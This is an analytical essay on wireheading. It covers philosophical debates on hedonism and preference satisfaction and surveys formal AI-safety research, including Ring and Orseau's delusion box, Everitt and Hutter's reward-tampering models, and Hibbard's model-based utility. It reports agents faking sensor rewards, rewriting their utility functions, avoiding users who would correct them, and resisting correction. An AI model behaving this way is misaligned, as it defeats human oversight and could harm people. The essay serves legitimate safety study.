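Critics who see uniform bliss as a sign of error usually argue that human values are complex. LessWrong's *complexity of value* defines this as the thesis that a few simple rules can't sum up what we care about. A related thesis, that value is fragile, holds that losing even a small part of it could be disastrous. For example, an AI with all our values except novelty might have everyone replay one optimal experience forever. So when a utility function ranks such a world first, critics infer that its designers left something out.

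In *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* (2010), Wei Dai shows that this inference isn't safe. He imagines an alien who has all the values of a typical human but also wants, above all else, to fill the universe with "orgasmium", a material that only produces pleasure. While the alien can't do this, he behaves much like anybody else. If he passes his values to a superintelligent AI, it correctly carries them out by filling the universe with orgasmium.

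Humans might resemble the alien to some degree, because many of our values don't seem to scale with resources. A person can have only so many close friends, and a second galaxy wouldn't improve the friendships. If a few values do keep growing, they will settle what happens to nearly everything. Suppose an AI has $R$ units of resources and spends $x$ of them on ordinary lives and the rest on bliss. Each unit spent on ordinary lives adds 10 to the total value until it has spent 100 units, after which more adds nothing. Each unit spent on bliss adds $b$, without limit. The total is

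$$V(x) = 10\min(x,100) + b(R-x).$$

If $b$ is 1, a unit spent on ordinary lives is at first worth ten times as much as a unit spent on bliss. An AI with 50 units spends them all on ordinary lives, and an AI with a million units spends 100 on ordinary lives and 999,900 on bliss. Almost the whole universe is in bliss in the second case, even though the function leaves out no human value. Everyone now alive can still keep an ordinary life. The AI gives up ordinary lives altogether only if $b$ is greater than 10, as it would for the alien.

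The result also depends on adding the values together, as Wei Dai acknowledges. If they multiply instead, bliss has no value in a universe without friendship or knowledge. The AI with a million units would then keep 100 of them for ordinary lives, however large $b$ was.

Wei Dai didn't claim to know that human values work like this, and he hesitated to publish because readers might use the post to excuse a favourite simple principle. A simple optimum is still some evidence of a missing value, since leaving a value out can easily produce one. To tell whether a value is missing or has levelled off, designers would have to examine how the function scores each good as resources grow, not just which world it ranks first.

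### Different kinds of bliss

Qualia Computing's *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* suggests that classical utilitarianism may imply a duty to convert the world into "utilitronium", fairly uniform matter and energy optimized for raw bliss. This duty would also include sending out probes to spread utilitronium across the galaxies at close to the speed of light.

Maximizing total pleasure in this way would probably not mean maximizing happy lives. Today, adding pleasure to the world requires improving somebody's life, because only living things feel pleasure. A future AI might be able to produce pleasure without a life around it. It could simulate a man's joy at the moment a woman accepts his marriage proposal and run it on a loop, without simulating the years in which the couple fell in love. It might also simulate each person alone. If 100 simulated people interact, each needs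 some representation of the others, which could take far more computing power than simulating 100 people on separate islands. If a butterfly sipping nectar produced the most pleasure per unit of computation, the best universe by this standard would repeat that moment as many times as possible.

A hedonist can reply that pleasure requires consciousness, and that consciousness may require something like a life, with memories and plans. Nobody knows whether it does. If she would stop wanting to maximize pleasure on learning that it doesn't, she cares about happy lives and has been using pleasure as a stand-in for them. Otherwise she would have to accept the butterflies. Carlsmith, who isn't a hedonist, warns against dismissing such a universe too quickly. He thinks the best possible pleasure would seem sublime to anyone who felt it, and nothing like the state of a drugged laboratory rat.

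The philosopher David Pearce wants to use biotechnology to raise the whole range of people's moods while leaving their preferences in place. Somebody's worst day might then feel better than her best day does now, but failing an exam would still feel worse than passing it, so she would still have a reason to study. Part of her pleasure would come directly from the change to her brain, but its ups and downs would depend on what happened to her. One can object that grief that feels better than today's joy is hardly grief. Still, people would continue to have friends and projects, so most of the objections to uniform bliss don't apply to his proposal.

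The Qualia Research Institute, which studies what makes experiences feel good or bad, has published a defence of wireheading. In *Wireheading Done Right*, Gómez-Emilsson (2016) defines wireheads as beings who have changed their reward systems to be happy all the time. He thinks most attempts fail because the brain adapts to a drug, and the person then feels bad without it. A person who avoided this could still become trapped in one kind of euphoria and lose interest in everything else. He proposes rotating between kinds of pleasure, each of which would make the next easier to reach. His two imaginary wireheads, Leona and Link, are energetic in the morning, have strange and creative experiences in the afternoon, and relax deeply at night. They keep learning, spend time with friends, and never feel compelled to stay in one state.

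Much of his case for this variety is economic. He fears that people stuck in one kind of bliss would lose out to "pure replicators", beings that care only about surviving and multiplying. An AI that controlled the world could protect blissful people from such competitors. If it valued only pleasure, it would keep Leona and Link's routine only if the routine produced more pleasure than any other use of the same resources. Someone could therefore welcome the life Gómez-Emilsson describes and still object to an AI that maximized pleasure.

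### Acting on an endorsement while unsure

For someone unsure about hedonism, the weight of the AI's endorsement of wireheading depends on where its utility function came from. If the designers wrote the function to count only pleasure, the endorsement is no evidence that hedonism is true, because the AI would endorse wireheading even if hedonism were false. The endorsement carries some weight if the AI instead worked out its values from broad evidence about people's lives and considered judgements, and could have reached a different answer.

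Near certainty in either direction is hard to defend. In the comments on Wei Dai's post, a reader whom others call Toby objected that the forum dismissed moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, too confidently. He cited a survey of philosophers in which 56.3 per cent leaned towards or accepted realism and 27.7 per cent leaned the other way. Another commenter replied that specialists in the field divided more evenly, at 42.5 to 38.2 per cent. Realism doesn't imply hedonism, but it allows that most people could be wrong about wireheading.

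When resources are plentiful, this uncertainty favours a mixture of blissful minds and ordinary lives. With 100 of the million units in the example above kept for ordinary lives, a hedonist would lose only 0.01 per cent of the bliss. If other things matter too, those 100 units would preserve all the value that ordinary lives can add. A designer who thought hedonism had a substantial chance of being true would therefore have good reason to create some blissful minds, but much weaker reason to wirehead people who objected.

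Wireheading everyone would also be very hard to undo. People in permanent bliss would have no wish to investigate whether it had been a mistake, and if the AI had replaced them with minimal minds, nobody would be able to. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* discusses the view that only a narrow range of futures achieves most of the possible value, and that futures that seem wonderful can fall far short. If that is right, uniform bliss would be dangerous to make permanent. So would a future of ordinary lives, which would fall far short if hedonism were true.

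A simple calculation shows how permanence raises the evidence needed. Let $p$ be the probability that wireheading is best, $G$ the gain if it is, and $L$ the loss if it isn't. If the AI had to choose now or never, wireheading would be worthwhile when $pG > (1-p)L$, so if the gain and loss were equal, $p$ would have to exceed 0.5. But suppose the AI can wait until further inquiry settles the question, and that waiting costs a fraction $d$ of the gain. Waiting is then worth $p(1-d)G$, because the AI wireheads people only if that turns out to be best. Acting at once is better only if

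$$pG-(1-p)L > p(1-d)G, \quad\text{which means}\quad \frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{L}{dG}.$$

If the gain and loss are equal and waiting loses 1 per cent of the gain, $p$ has to exceed about 0.99. If people could reverse a mistake easily enough to make the loss a hundredth as large, the threshold would fall back to 0.5. It would also fall if inquiry were unlikely ever to settle the question, since the AI would then gain little by waiting. Pearce's proposal needs less evidence than uniform bliss because people would keep their preferences and their ability to learn, so they could still decide that they had made a mistake.

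## Formal models of whether an agent would wirehead itself

An AI that ranks outcomes by a utility function may also be able to change that function. If its task is hard, rewriting the function to give every outcome a high score might seem easier than doing the task. Whether an AI would do this, or would fake its own sensor readings to get a high score, depends on what its utility function measures and on whether it judges a change by its current function or the new one.

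### A choice between paperclips and a high score

Suppose an AI's utility function counts the paperclips that exist at the end of the year. If the AI leaves the function alone, there will be 1,000,000. It could instead rewrite the function so that every outcome scores $10^{100}$. It would then have no reason to keep working, and only the 10 paperclips it had already made would exist.

| | Leave the function alone | Rewrite it |
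|---|---|---|
| Paperclips at the end of the year | 1,000,000 | 10 |
| Score by the present function | 1,000,000 | 10 |
| Score by the rewritten function | $10^{100}$ | $10^{100}$ |
| Score by whichever function the AI would then have | 1,000,000 | $10^{100}$ |

The AI's present function scores rewriting very low. The rewritten function doesn't favour it either, because it gives every outcome the same score. Rewriting wins only if the AI scores each option by the function it would have after taking that option. This comparison mixes two scales, like concluding that a man who measures 180 in centimetres is taller than one who measures 1.9 in metres. Maximizing utility doesn't require such a comparison, so it is inaccurate to say that a utility maximizer simply wants the highest number. But a designer could, perhaps unintentionally, build an AI that makes the comparison.

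### The delusion box

An AI could also leave its function alone and tamper with the information that reaches it. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau studied this with an imaginary device called the delusion box, which lets an agent alter its observations before it receives them. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program $d$ for the box. If the world sends the observation $o^e$, the agent sees $o = d(o^e)$. At the start, the box passes everything through unchanged.

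Ring and Orseau consider four versions of AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal learner with unlimited computing power. The agents differ mainly in what gives them utility.

The reinforcement-learning agent gets utility from a reward between 0 and 1 that arrives as part of each observation. It programs the box to show a reward of 1 for ever. Let $p$ be the probability it assigns to having such a box, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if it has one and doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least $p$ per step. Not using it is worth at most $p\bar r + (1-p)$, on the generous assumption that the agent would get full reward in a world without a box. So the agent uses the box at the latest when

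$$p > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

If honest work brings an average reward of 0.5, the agent will use the box once it is about 67 per cent sure that the box exists. If honest work brings 0.9, it might wait until it is 91 per cent sure.

The goal-seeking agent gets utility once, when its observations show that it has reached a goal, and each step of delay halves that utility. It programs the box to show the shortest series of observations that counts as success. If really reaching the goal takes ten steps and faking it takes three, a probability of $2^{-7}$ (less than 1 per cent) that the box exists is enough to make the fake worth trying.

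The prediction-seeking agent gets utility each time it correctly predicts its next observation. It has the box produce a regular sequence that it can always predict.

The knowledge-seeking agent gets utility from ruling out possible worlds. It avoids relying on the box because it can't learn which world it is in from observations it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau argue this for a version of the agent that already knows how its environment works, and expect similar behavior from the version that has to learn this. They present their results as "statements" supported by "arguments", which are less rigorous than theorems with proofs.

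Not every agent whose utility depends on its observations will delude itself. The knowledge-seeking agent has this kind of utility, but it resists the delusion box because the box can't supply the knowledge it seeks. It still isn't a good design to copy, since an agent that cares only about learning has no reason to care what its experiments do to people.

A self-deluding agent need not be passive. The reinforcement-learning agent fakes only its reward and still sees everything else, so it can go on planning. Ring and Orseau also consider a world that can overwrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the only alternative to the agent's own code is a "simpleton" program that always shows itself a reward of 0. The best policy for the reinforcement learner is then the same as for an agent whose only aim is to survive, because it gets full reward as long as its code is intact. The goal-seeking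 and prediction-seeking agents have a harder problem, because their fake observations replace their view of the world and they can't watch for danger. Before deluding themselves, they might look for safety by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats.

### Utility functions over a model of the world

In 2012, Hibbard proposed a remedy he called model-based utility functions. The agent uses its observations to build a model of the world, and its utility function scores the world as the model describes it. A cleaning robot that loses points for the dirt it sees can improve its score by closing its eyes. If it loses points for the dirt in its model, closing its eyes doesn't help, because the dirt is still in the model. Hibbard gave examples of agents with such functions that choose not to use a delusion box.

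He thinks his own motives work this way. He predicts that if he became addicted to methamphetamine, he would stop valuing his health and his relationship with his wife. He cares about these things now, so he doesn't take the drug. This explanation depends both on what his motives are about and on his judging the change by his present motives. A person could care about her health and her marriage and still choose the drug if she judged the choice by what she would want once addicted.

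A model-based utility function also needs an accurate model. Hibbard accepts this, but points out that an inaccurate model causes simpler problems than wireheading. For example, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer.

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, give a short formal version of Hibbard's argument. They divide the state of the world, $s$, into an "inner state" $\check s$ and a self-delusion $d_s$. For an AI that plays chess, the inner state includes the position on the board, and $d_s$ describes what the AI has done to its sensors. A utility function is "inner state based" if it gives the same score to a given inner state whatever has happened to the sensors. Their Theorem 22 states that the value of an action $a$ is then

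$$V_u(a)=\sum_{\check s} B(\check s\mid a)\,u(\check s),$$

where $B(\check s\mid a)$ is the probability the agent assigns to the inner state $\check s$ if it takes that action. The proof is one line of algebra. Since the function ignores the sensors, summing over everything that might have happened to them leaves only the probabilities of the inner states.

Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and the AI thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of winning and a 40 per cent chance of losing. The game's expected value is then 0.2, and jamming its sensors doesn't change this figure. If the jamming took time away from the game, the figure would fall. The theorem implies only that the AI gains nothing from the false reading, not that it will never jam its sensors.

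Example 23 in the same paper shows how much the theorem depends on its assumption. It gives an agent the utility function

$$u^{\mathrm{RL}}(s)=d_s(u'(s)),$$

where $u'(s)$ is the score that honest sensors would report and $d_s$ turns it into the score that the actual sensors report. With honest sensors the chess game is still worth 0.2. With sensors stuck at 1 it is worth 1, so the AI jams them. An honest win would also score 1, but only if the AI could be certain of winning. Everitt and Hutter write that this function "strongly endorses self-delusion". It is nevertheless a function of the state of the world, because the AI's sensors are part of the world. Defining utility over the world is therefore not enough to prevent self-wireheading, unless the function also leaves out the parts of the world that report the score.

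The theorem also assumes that designers can separate the inner state from the sensors in the AI's representation of the world. That could be very hard in a neural network, because people may not know which numbers represent the board.

### An AI that learns its utility function

Designers who can't write down the right utility function might have the AI learn it from the rewards people give. Everitt and Hutter show that this brings back a motive for tampering. Their chess agent has two hypotheses about the true utility function. Both assign 0 to a neutral position, but the first assigns −1 to a lost game and the second assigns 1. The agent gives the first hypothesis a probability of 2/3 and the second 1/3. It can lose on purpose and make its sensor report a reward of 1. Only the second hypothesis fits a lost game with that reward, so the agent becomes certain of it and values the result at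 1. It therefore prefers losing with a forged reward to the neutral position, although it initially thought losing was probably bad.

Everitt and Hutter's solution allows the agent to take an action only if the rewards it expects to observe afterwards match those implied by its current beliefs about the true function. Losing the game and forging a reward of 1 breaks this rule, because the agent is certain it will see a 1 but believes there is only a 1/3 chance that a lost game deserves one. Under the restriction, the agent values a lost game at $\frac{2}{3}(-1)+\frac{1}{3}(1)=-\frac{1}{3}$, so it prefers the neutral position.

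They also tested the idea in a toy world with 20 states, combining five inner states with four settings of the reward sensor. An ordinary reinforcement learner always chose a state in which the sensor was stuck at the maximum reward. In most versions of the experiment, the restriction limited the other agent to states with accurate sensors. But the agent took only one action and received one reward, and Everitt and Hutter leave longer interactions to future work. They note that if the candidates include a function like $u^{\mathrm{RL}}$, no observed reward will count against it. Designers would have to exclude such functions or give them a very low starting probability.

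### Which function scores the change

A function that ignores the AI's sensors could still be open to rewriting. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, consider an agent that can replace its utility function at every step. Each action has two parts, something the agent does in the world and the utility function it will have next. They compare three ways of valuing an action at time $t$:

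$$Q^{\text{hedonistic}}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{ig}}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{k+1}(h_k)\Big]$$

$$Q^{\text{ignorant}}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{ig}}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{t}(h_k)\Big]$$

$$Q^{\text{realistic}}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{re}}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{t}(h_k)\Big]$$

Here $h_k$ is the history of the world up to step $k$, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later utility count for less. The agent's current utility function is $u_t$, and $u_{k+1}$ is the one it will have chosen by the end of step $k$. The expectation $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ig}}$ leaves out the effect that changes to the agent have on its later behaviour, and $\mathbb{E}_{\text{re}}$ includes it.

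The hedonistic agent scores each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. Its best plan is to adopt a function that gives every outcome the highest possible score, 1. This plan is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$, the most any plan could be worth. Everitt and colleagues note that the plan is still best if the agent foresees how it will behave afterwards. "Hedonistic" refers only to this scoring rule. It doesn't imply that the agent feels pleasure or that a person who accepts hedonism must follow the rule.

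The ignorant agent judges outcomes by its present utility function but assumes that it will go on acting as it does now, whatever it does to itself. The paperclip maximizer designed this way would expect 1,000,000 clips whether or not it rewrote its function, so it would be indifferent to rewriting it. An ignorant agent has no reason to tamper with itself, but may do so by accident. For example, a Mars rover of this kind might drive into a rock and damage its computer because its plans didn't allow for the damage.

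The realistic agent uses its current function and foresees how a change would affect its behaviour. It expects 10 clips if it rewrites its function and 1,000,000 if it doesn't, so it leaves the function alone. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts with an optimal policy, every later policy it adopts will also choose optimal actions by the original function in the situations the agent actually reaches. It can still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster. Hibbard had shown only that some optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified, whereas this result covers all optimal policies.

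The paper illustrates the difference with an AI that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. The AI discovers a bug that lets it type a command setting its utility to 1 in all circumstances. A hedonistic agent enters the command, but a realistic agent doesn't, because it would then stop trying to win.

The result covers changes to the agent's utility function but not to its inputs. If the function counts reported wins, the realistic chess player will keep the function and may still hack the chess program to report a win. A designer therefore has to remove the motive to change the function and the motive to tamper with the inputs separately.

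| | The function scores the AI's inputs | The function scores the world outside the AI's sensors |
|---|---|---|
| The AI judges a change by the function it would have afterwards | Motive to fake inputs or rewrite the function | Motive to rewrite the function |
| The AI judges a change by its present function and foresees the effects | Motive to fake inputs | No motive to do either, under the assumptions of both 2016 papers |

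### Keeping a function and accepting corrections

An AI that protects its utility function will also protect a bad one. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a small grid on which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its designers want diamonds, but the reward function mistakenly starts out rewarding rocks and penalizing diamonds. If the agent passes a square that represents the user, the user corrects the function. Other squares let the agent change the function's settings itself.

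A standard reinforcement learner changes the settings so that rocks and diamonds both earn reward, then collects both. With two rocks and a diamond in the goal area, it receives a reward of 3, while the intended reward function would give −1. An agent that foresees the effects of changes and judges them by its current reward function leaves the settings alone. But it also avoids the user, because a correction would stop it from collecting rocks, and so it continues to collect them.

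An agent that uses its present reward function but ignores the effect of future changes to it does what the designers wanted. It collects diamonds without touching the settings or avoiding the user. This ignorance looked like a defect in the Mars rover but is useful here, though it still means the agent won't protect its reward function from accidents.

Another of their designs treats the user's correction as evidence about a true reward function that the agent can't alter. This agent goes to the user as soon as possible if it knows the user is trustworthy. But Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent eager for such evidence might forcefully interrogate people to get it.

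All these results assume that changing the function has no other effect on the world. Suppose somebody offers the paperclip maximizer 2,000,000 clips if it rewrites its function, and can check its code to confirm the change. The rewrite then scores higher under its present function, since 2,000,000 clips are better than 1,000,000. An agent might also change its function to convince others that it will cooperate with them. The formal models exclude these cases, but a real AI that people or other machines can inspect might well face them.

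### Pointing a function at the world

The safest entry in the table requires a function that scores the world, and nobody has a general method for writing one. Yudkowsky has illustrated the difficulty with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. Suppose an AI sees only part of the grid, on a screen, and its designers want the whole grid to contain as many gliders as possible, which are small patterns that travel across it. If the AI's utility function scores what appears on the screen, the AI can satisfy it by controlling the screen. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone could in practice build a powerful AI to pursue a goal in the outside world unless its utility function explicitly scored a model of that world.

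Every AI has to calculate its utility from its inputs and memory, but it can use them as evidence about gliders without assigning utility to the inputs and memory themselves. Similarly, a doctor uses a thermometer to learn about a patient's temperature without aiming to lower the reading itself.

In the Game of Life, designers know the rules and can define a glider exactly. They don't have a complete theory of the real world, and an AI might replace the theory it starts with. If its utility function refers to objects in Newton's physics and it later models the world with quantum mechanics, somebody or something has to translate the function into the new terms. Everitt and Hutter list this problem, "ontology identification", among those their proposal leaves open. "Human pleasure" would be even harder to translate than "glider", because nobody can define it exactly in today's terms.

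An AI's model of the world is also stored in memory, so an AI that can edit its memory can edit the model. Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, examine agents that can modify their own internal parts. Their cleaning robot gets more reward when it believes that the room is tidy. It could overwrite this belief in memory with whichever belief earns the most reward. It could also replace the routine that updates its beliefs with one that treats every observation as proof that the room is tidy. Majha and colleagues say it is unclear whether an agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' theorem would have a motive to do this.

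The answer seems to depend on which beliefs the function scores. If the robot judges the edit by its present model and scores only the room, it will reject the edit, like the paperclip-predicting machine in the reply to muflax. But if the function scores whatever the robot will believe later, the edit gets a high score. Both functions score the robot's model in some sense, but only the first is about the state of the room.

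Majha and colleagues also ran simulations on small grids with an approximation of AIXI. Depending on the version, stepping on a special tile replaced the agent's reward signal, its reward function, its observations or the process that produced the observations. In the reward-signal version, the tile set the reward to about $10^{16}$, far more than the agent could earn without it. Agents that planned far enough ahead consistently stepped on the tile, while those that planned only a short way ahead didn't always notice the opportunity. None of the simulations let the agent edit its beliefs.

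### From the AI's score to people's pleasure

Suppose designers solved all these problems and gave an AI a utility function that measured how much pleasure people feel. In Everitt and Hutter's terms, people's brains are part of the inner state, just as the chess board is. The AI would have a strong motive to produce that pleasure but none to fake its own readings of it, since fake readings wouldn't increase anyone's pleasure.

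Suppose ordinary life has a pleasure level of 6 on a scale of 0 to 10, and the AI has three options.

| | People's actual pleasure | The AI's reading of it |
|---|---|---|
| Leave people as they are | 6 | 6 |
| Fake the reading | 6 | 10 |
| Wirehead people | 10 | 10 |

An AI that scores its readings can get a 10 by wireheading people or by faking the reading, and faking it is likely to be much easier. If the designers change the AI's function to score actual pleasure, only wireheading people gets a 10. Removing the motive for self-wireheading could therefore make this AI more dangerous to people, although an AI that faked its readings might also threaten anyone who could stop it. If the pleasure-scoring AI also judged changes to its function by its current function and foresaw their effects, it would resist designers who saw the danger too late and tried to correct it.

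Everitt and Hutter compare their agents to people who are offered Nozick's experience machine. They say that a reinforcement learner would enter it and an agent with a utility function over states of the world would not. But whether the second agent would refuse depends on its utility function. A woman who values only her own pleasure could enter because she correctly foresees that the machine would give her more of it. An AI that values only people's pleasure could put everyone in the machine for the same reason.

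An AI built to maximize people's approval instead of pleasure could drug a person into approving of everything. Everitt and Hutter's model doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the person sees the state of the world and sends the AI a reward matching that state's true value, and that tampering can occur only after the person sends it. Designers would have to decide whether the person's brain counts as an instrument that the AI must not touch or as part of the world that it should improve. Judging changes by the AI's present utility function wouldn't settle this, because that rule protects the utility function and not the person's preferences.

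## Whether satisfying preferences rules wireheading out

Designers might try to avoid wireheading by having an AI give people what they want instead of what feels good. This might not protect people who don't want to be wireheaded, because an AI could also satisfy their preferences by changing them. If Ann has a banana and would prefer an apple, somebody can bring her an apple or get her to prefer the banana. In *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, the philosopher Alexandra Zinke points out that preference utilitarianism, which tells us to maximize the overall satisfaction of preferences, doesn't favour either method. Ann's preference can also be satisfied without her knowing it.

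Sometimes changing the preference seems right. Zinke imagines a teenager who longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice. Singing lessons won't help, so her parents might try to interest her in painting or sport. In another of Zinke's examples, a couple want to spend their honeymoon together and can afford only one trip, but he wants to go to the sea and she wants to go to the mountains. They can't both get what they want unless one of them changes preference.

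Zinke then imagines an extreme version, a "preference adjustment machine" that deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences and gives that person the strongest possible preference for everything that is already the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon happens to be even, the person passionately wants it to be even. A preference utilitarian who doesn't mind how preferences get satisfied should plug everybody in, including people who object. One might object that people also have preferences about their preferences, such as the wish that nobody tamper with them. Zinke answers that the machine can change those first.

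Using the machine isn't wireheading, because it need not give anyone pleasure. But wireheading could have the same effect, since a person who wants only bliss and gets it has no unsatisfied preferences. *Hedonic hijacking* means raising a person's measured satisfaction by changing what she feels or wants, against her earlier preferences. Whether hedonic hijacking is bad under a theory of preference satisfaction depends on which preferences the theory counts.

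### One choice under four rules

Suppose an AI can either leave a woman as she is for ten periods or wirehead her at the start. An ordinary life satisfies her wants at a level of 6 out of 10 in each period. If the AI wireheads her, she wants only bliss. Wireheading satisfies that want at a level of 10 and her earlier wants at a level of 0.

| What the AI counts | Leave her as she is | Wirehead her |
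|---|---|---|
| The wants she has now | 60 | 0 |
| The wants she has in each period | 60 | 100 |
| The wants she has at the end | 60 | 100 |
| Unsatisfied wants only (the "debit view") | −40 | −100 |

If only her present wants count, wireheading is far worse, because it gives her nothing she now wants. If the AI scores each period by the wants she has in that period, wireheading is better. Wireheading is also better if the AI asks her only at the end how well all ten periods went, because a wirehead will be delighted with them.

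The debit view comes from Peter Singer, who held that nobody gains anything when we create a want and then satisfy it. In each period, an ordinary life falls 4 points short of satisfying the woman's wants, while wireheading falls 10 points short of satisfying her old wants. Satisfying her new wants does not offset this shortfall.

The four rules give different answers because they differ in how they count the wants the AI erases and the wants it creates. Wireheading comes out best under a rule that counts the created wants in its favour and no longer counts the erased ones against it.

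Jeff Kaufman (2012), in *Wireheading, Hedons, Preferences*, finds forced wireheading repellent and wonders whether this is because preferences matter more than happiness. He notes that only current preferences would explain his reaction, because people who had tried the wire might want it to continue even more strongly than they had wanted to avoid it. But current preferences also give answers he can't accept. A small child may badly want to hold a glowing coal, and a fetus has no preferences yet that would count against its mother's heavy drinking. Kaufman concludes that neither theory fits his intuitions, but that happiness comes closer.

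### Parfit's drug and Arneson's pill

The best-known objection to adding up satisfied desires comes from an appendix to Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*, quoted in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (Heathwood 2019). Parfit offers to improve your life by injecting you with an addictive drug. From then on, you will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful, but the desire becomes very painful if you don't satisfy it within an hour. Parfit will give you all the drug you need, so you will never feel this pain.

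Suppose your wish not to be an addict has a strength of 50 and each morning's desire for the drug has a strength of 10. Within a week the satisfied desires outweigh the frustrated wish, and their total keeps growing for the rest of your life. Yet the drug doesn't seem to have done you any good. A hedonist can agree, since it gives you no pleasure. In this respect, a theory that adds up satisfied desires is easier to exploit than hedonism, because satisfying the new desires doesn't have to feel good.

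Parfit suggested that the theory should count "global" preferences, which are about a whole life or a large part of one. You would probably prefer a life without the addiction, even though it contains fewer satisfied desires. Heathwood thinks this approach gives the wrong answer in other cases. He imagines someone who diverts a runaway trolley onto himself to save five strangers. The hero prefers the outcome in which he dies, but it surely isn't the better one for him. Global preferences also offer little protection against an AI that can change them. The woman in the example now prefers an ordinary life as a whole, but after the operation she will prefer a life of bliss.

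Heathwood's own solution is to count a desire only if the person finds its object genuinely appealing; being disposed to pursue it isn't enough. He can therefore deny that the drug benefits an addict who is driven to take it but isn't attracted to it. The same test would exclude a wire that produced only craving, but not one that people found wonderful.

The philosopher Richard Arneson described a pill that replaces all of a person's tastes with tastes for casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. St. Jules (2024) adapts the case in *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*. In this version, Arneson loves his spouse Sam, his family and friends, philosophy and mountain biking, and the pill would make him abandon them all and spend his days happily reading about science. He would be better off by every general measure of satisfaction or happiness,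 and unlike the user of an experience machine, he would have no false beliefs about his life.

John Rawls called people who would take such a pill "bare persons". They are ready to give up any conviction or attachment for the promise of greater overall satisfaction. St. Jules accepts that such people might exist and that the pill could be good for them. But if Arneson cares more about Sam than about his own level of satisfaction, St. Jules thinks the pill would make Arneson's life worse, however satisfied it left him.

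One could answer that people are often wrong about what is good for them. St. Jules agrees, and thinks we can correct someone who neglects wants she has or will have, such as a young woman who gives too little weight to what she will care about at sixty. But if Arneson refuses the pill, nobody will ever have the wants it would create, so he hasn't neglected anyone's wants, including his own. This seems to me the best reply to the claim that a wirehead would be grateful afterwards. Her gratitude would count if she were going to feel it anyway, but she will feel it only if the AI operates.

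### Counting wants that exist whatever the AI does

St. Jules draws on an idea from Brian Barry, Krister Bykvist and other philosophers that we have reason to satisfy preferences but no reason to create them just to satisfy them. One version counts only the wants that will exist whatever anyone chooses. That includes the woman's present wants but not her later desire for bliss, so wireheading loses by 60 to 0.

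This rule also handles Kaufman's cases better than a rule that counts only present wants. The child will hate being burned, and that aversion doesn't depend on whether we hand over the coal. If the pregnant woman is going to have the baby anyway, the child will presumably want a healthy brain whether or not she drinks.

But a powerful AI's choices could affect nearly everything people later want, and even who is born, since small changes in when people meet and have children lead to different children. Few of the wants people have a century from now would then have existed regardless of what the AI chose, so the rule would give those people's wants almost no weight. In *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan (2025) presses a related objection that Singer had already accepted. If we count only effects on those who will exist anyway, the interests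 of a being whose every desire will be frustrated give us no reason not to create it.

St. Jules doesn't accept this strict form of the rule. He favours a version that counts wants if they actually come to exist, which would include those of the miserable being. But once an AI has wireheaded someone, her desire for bliss also actually exists, so the view needs a further rule that newly created wants can't fully make up for the frustration of old ones. St. Jules also expects views of this family to imply less priority for preventing human extinction, which some readers will consider a serious flaw, because on these views the absence of future satisfied people isn't a loss in itself.

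A compromise would be to give created wants a fraction $w$ of the weight of existing ones. Wireheading the woman then scores $100w$ against 60, so the AI leaves her alone as long as $w$ is below 0.6. But if the AI could create wants ten times as strong and satisfy them all, $w$ would have to be below 0.06. St. Jules rejects a compromise of this kind because it still lets outsiders impose wants on someone if the gain is large enough.

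### The wish to stay the same

In *Hidden Desires*, Yu (2022) thinks the theory that people are better off when they get what they want can handle many of these cases without a special rule. He discusses Dale Dorsey's example of Faith, an Air Force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut. She can take the final tests for becoming one, which she would pass, or take a pill that makes her want to be a pilot just as strongly. Since the two desires would be equally strong, the theory seems to imply that she should be indifferent between the tests and the pill.

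Yu replies that a real person in Faith's position would have other desires that the story leaves out. She probably wants to keep the ambitions that make her who she is. She may also want to live a meaningful life and to avoid having drugs change her mind for her. Suppose one such desire has a strength of 3. Becoming an astronaut then scores $5+3=8$, and taking the pill scores $5-3=2$.

A critic could add that the pill also gives Faith an opposite desire, to lose her old ambition, with a strength of 3. The pill then scores 5, which is less than 8. But if the opposite desire has a strength of 6, the two options are equal, and above 6 the pill scores higher. Yu accepts this result as far as Faith's self-interest goes, but suggests that self-respect might still give her a reason to refuse.

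A human pharmacist might find it difficult to make the opposite desire strong enough, but an AI that could rewrite brains could simply make it stronger. Let $h$ be the total strength of the woman's desires not to be changed in the ten-period example. An ordinary life is then worth $60+h$ and wireheading is worth $100-h$, so the AI leaves her alone if $h$ is more than 20. If the AI could give her bliss worth 100 a period instead of 10, $h$ would have to be more than 470. Hidden desires increase the amount of bliss needed for wireheading to be worth more than an ordinary life, but an AI with enough control over somebody's mind can provide that much.

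Yu and Zinke also disagree about whether wireheading has to frustrate any preferences. Yu counts Faith's wish to keep her ambition as frustrated if she takes the pill. On Zinke's account, changing that wish first avoids frustrating it. Zinke admits one possible exception, a wish that nobody interfere with that very wish, because removing it would violate it. She adds that satisfying all the other preferences might outweigh the violation.

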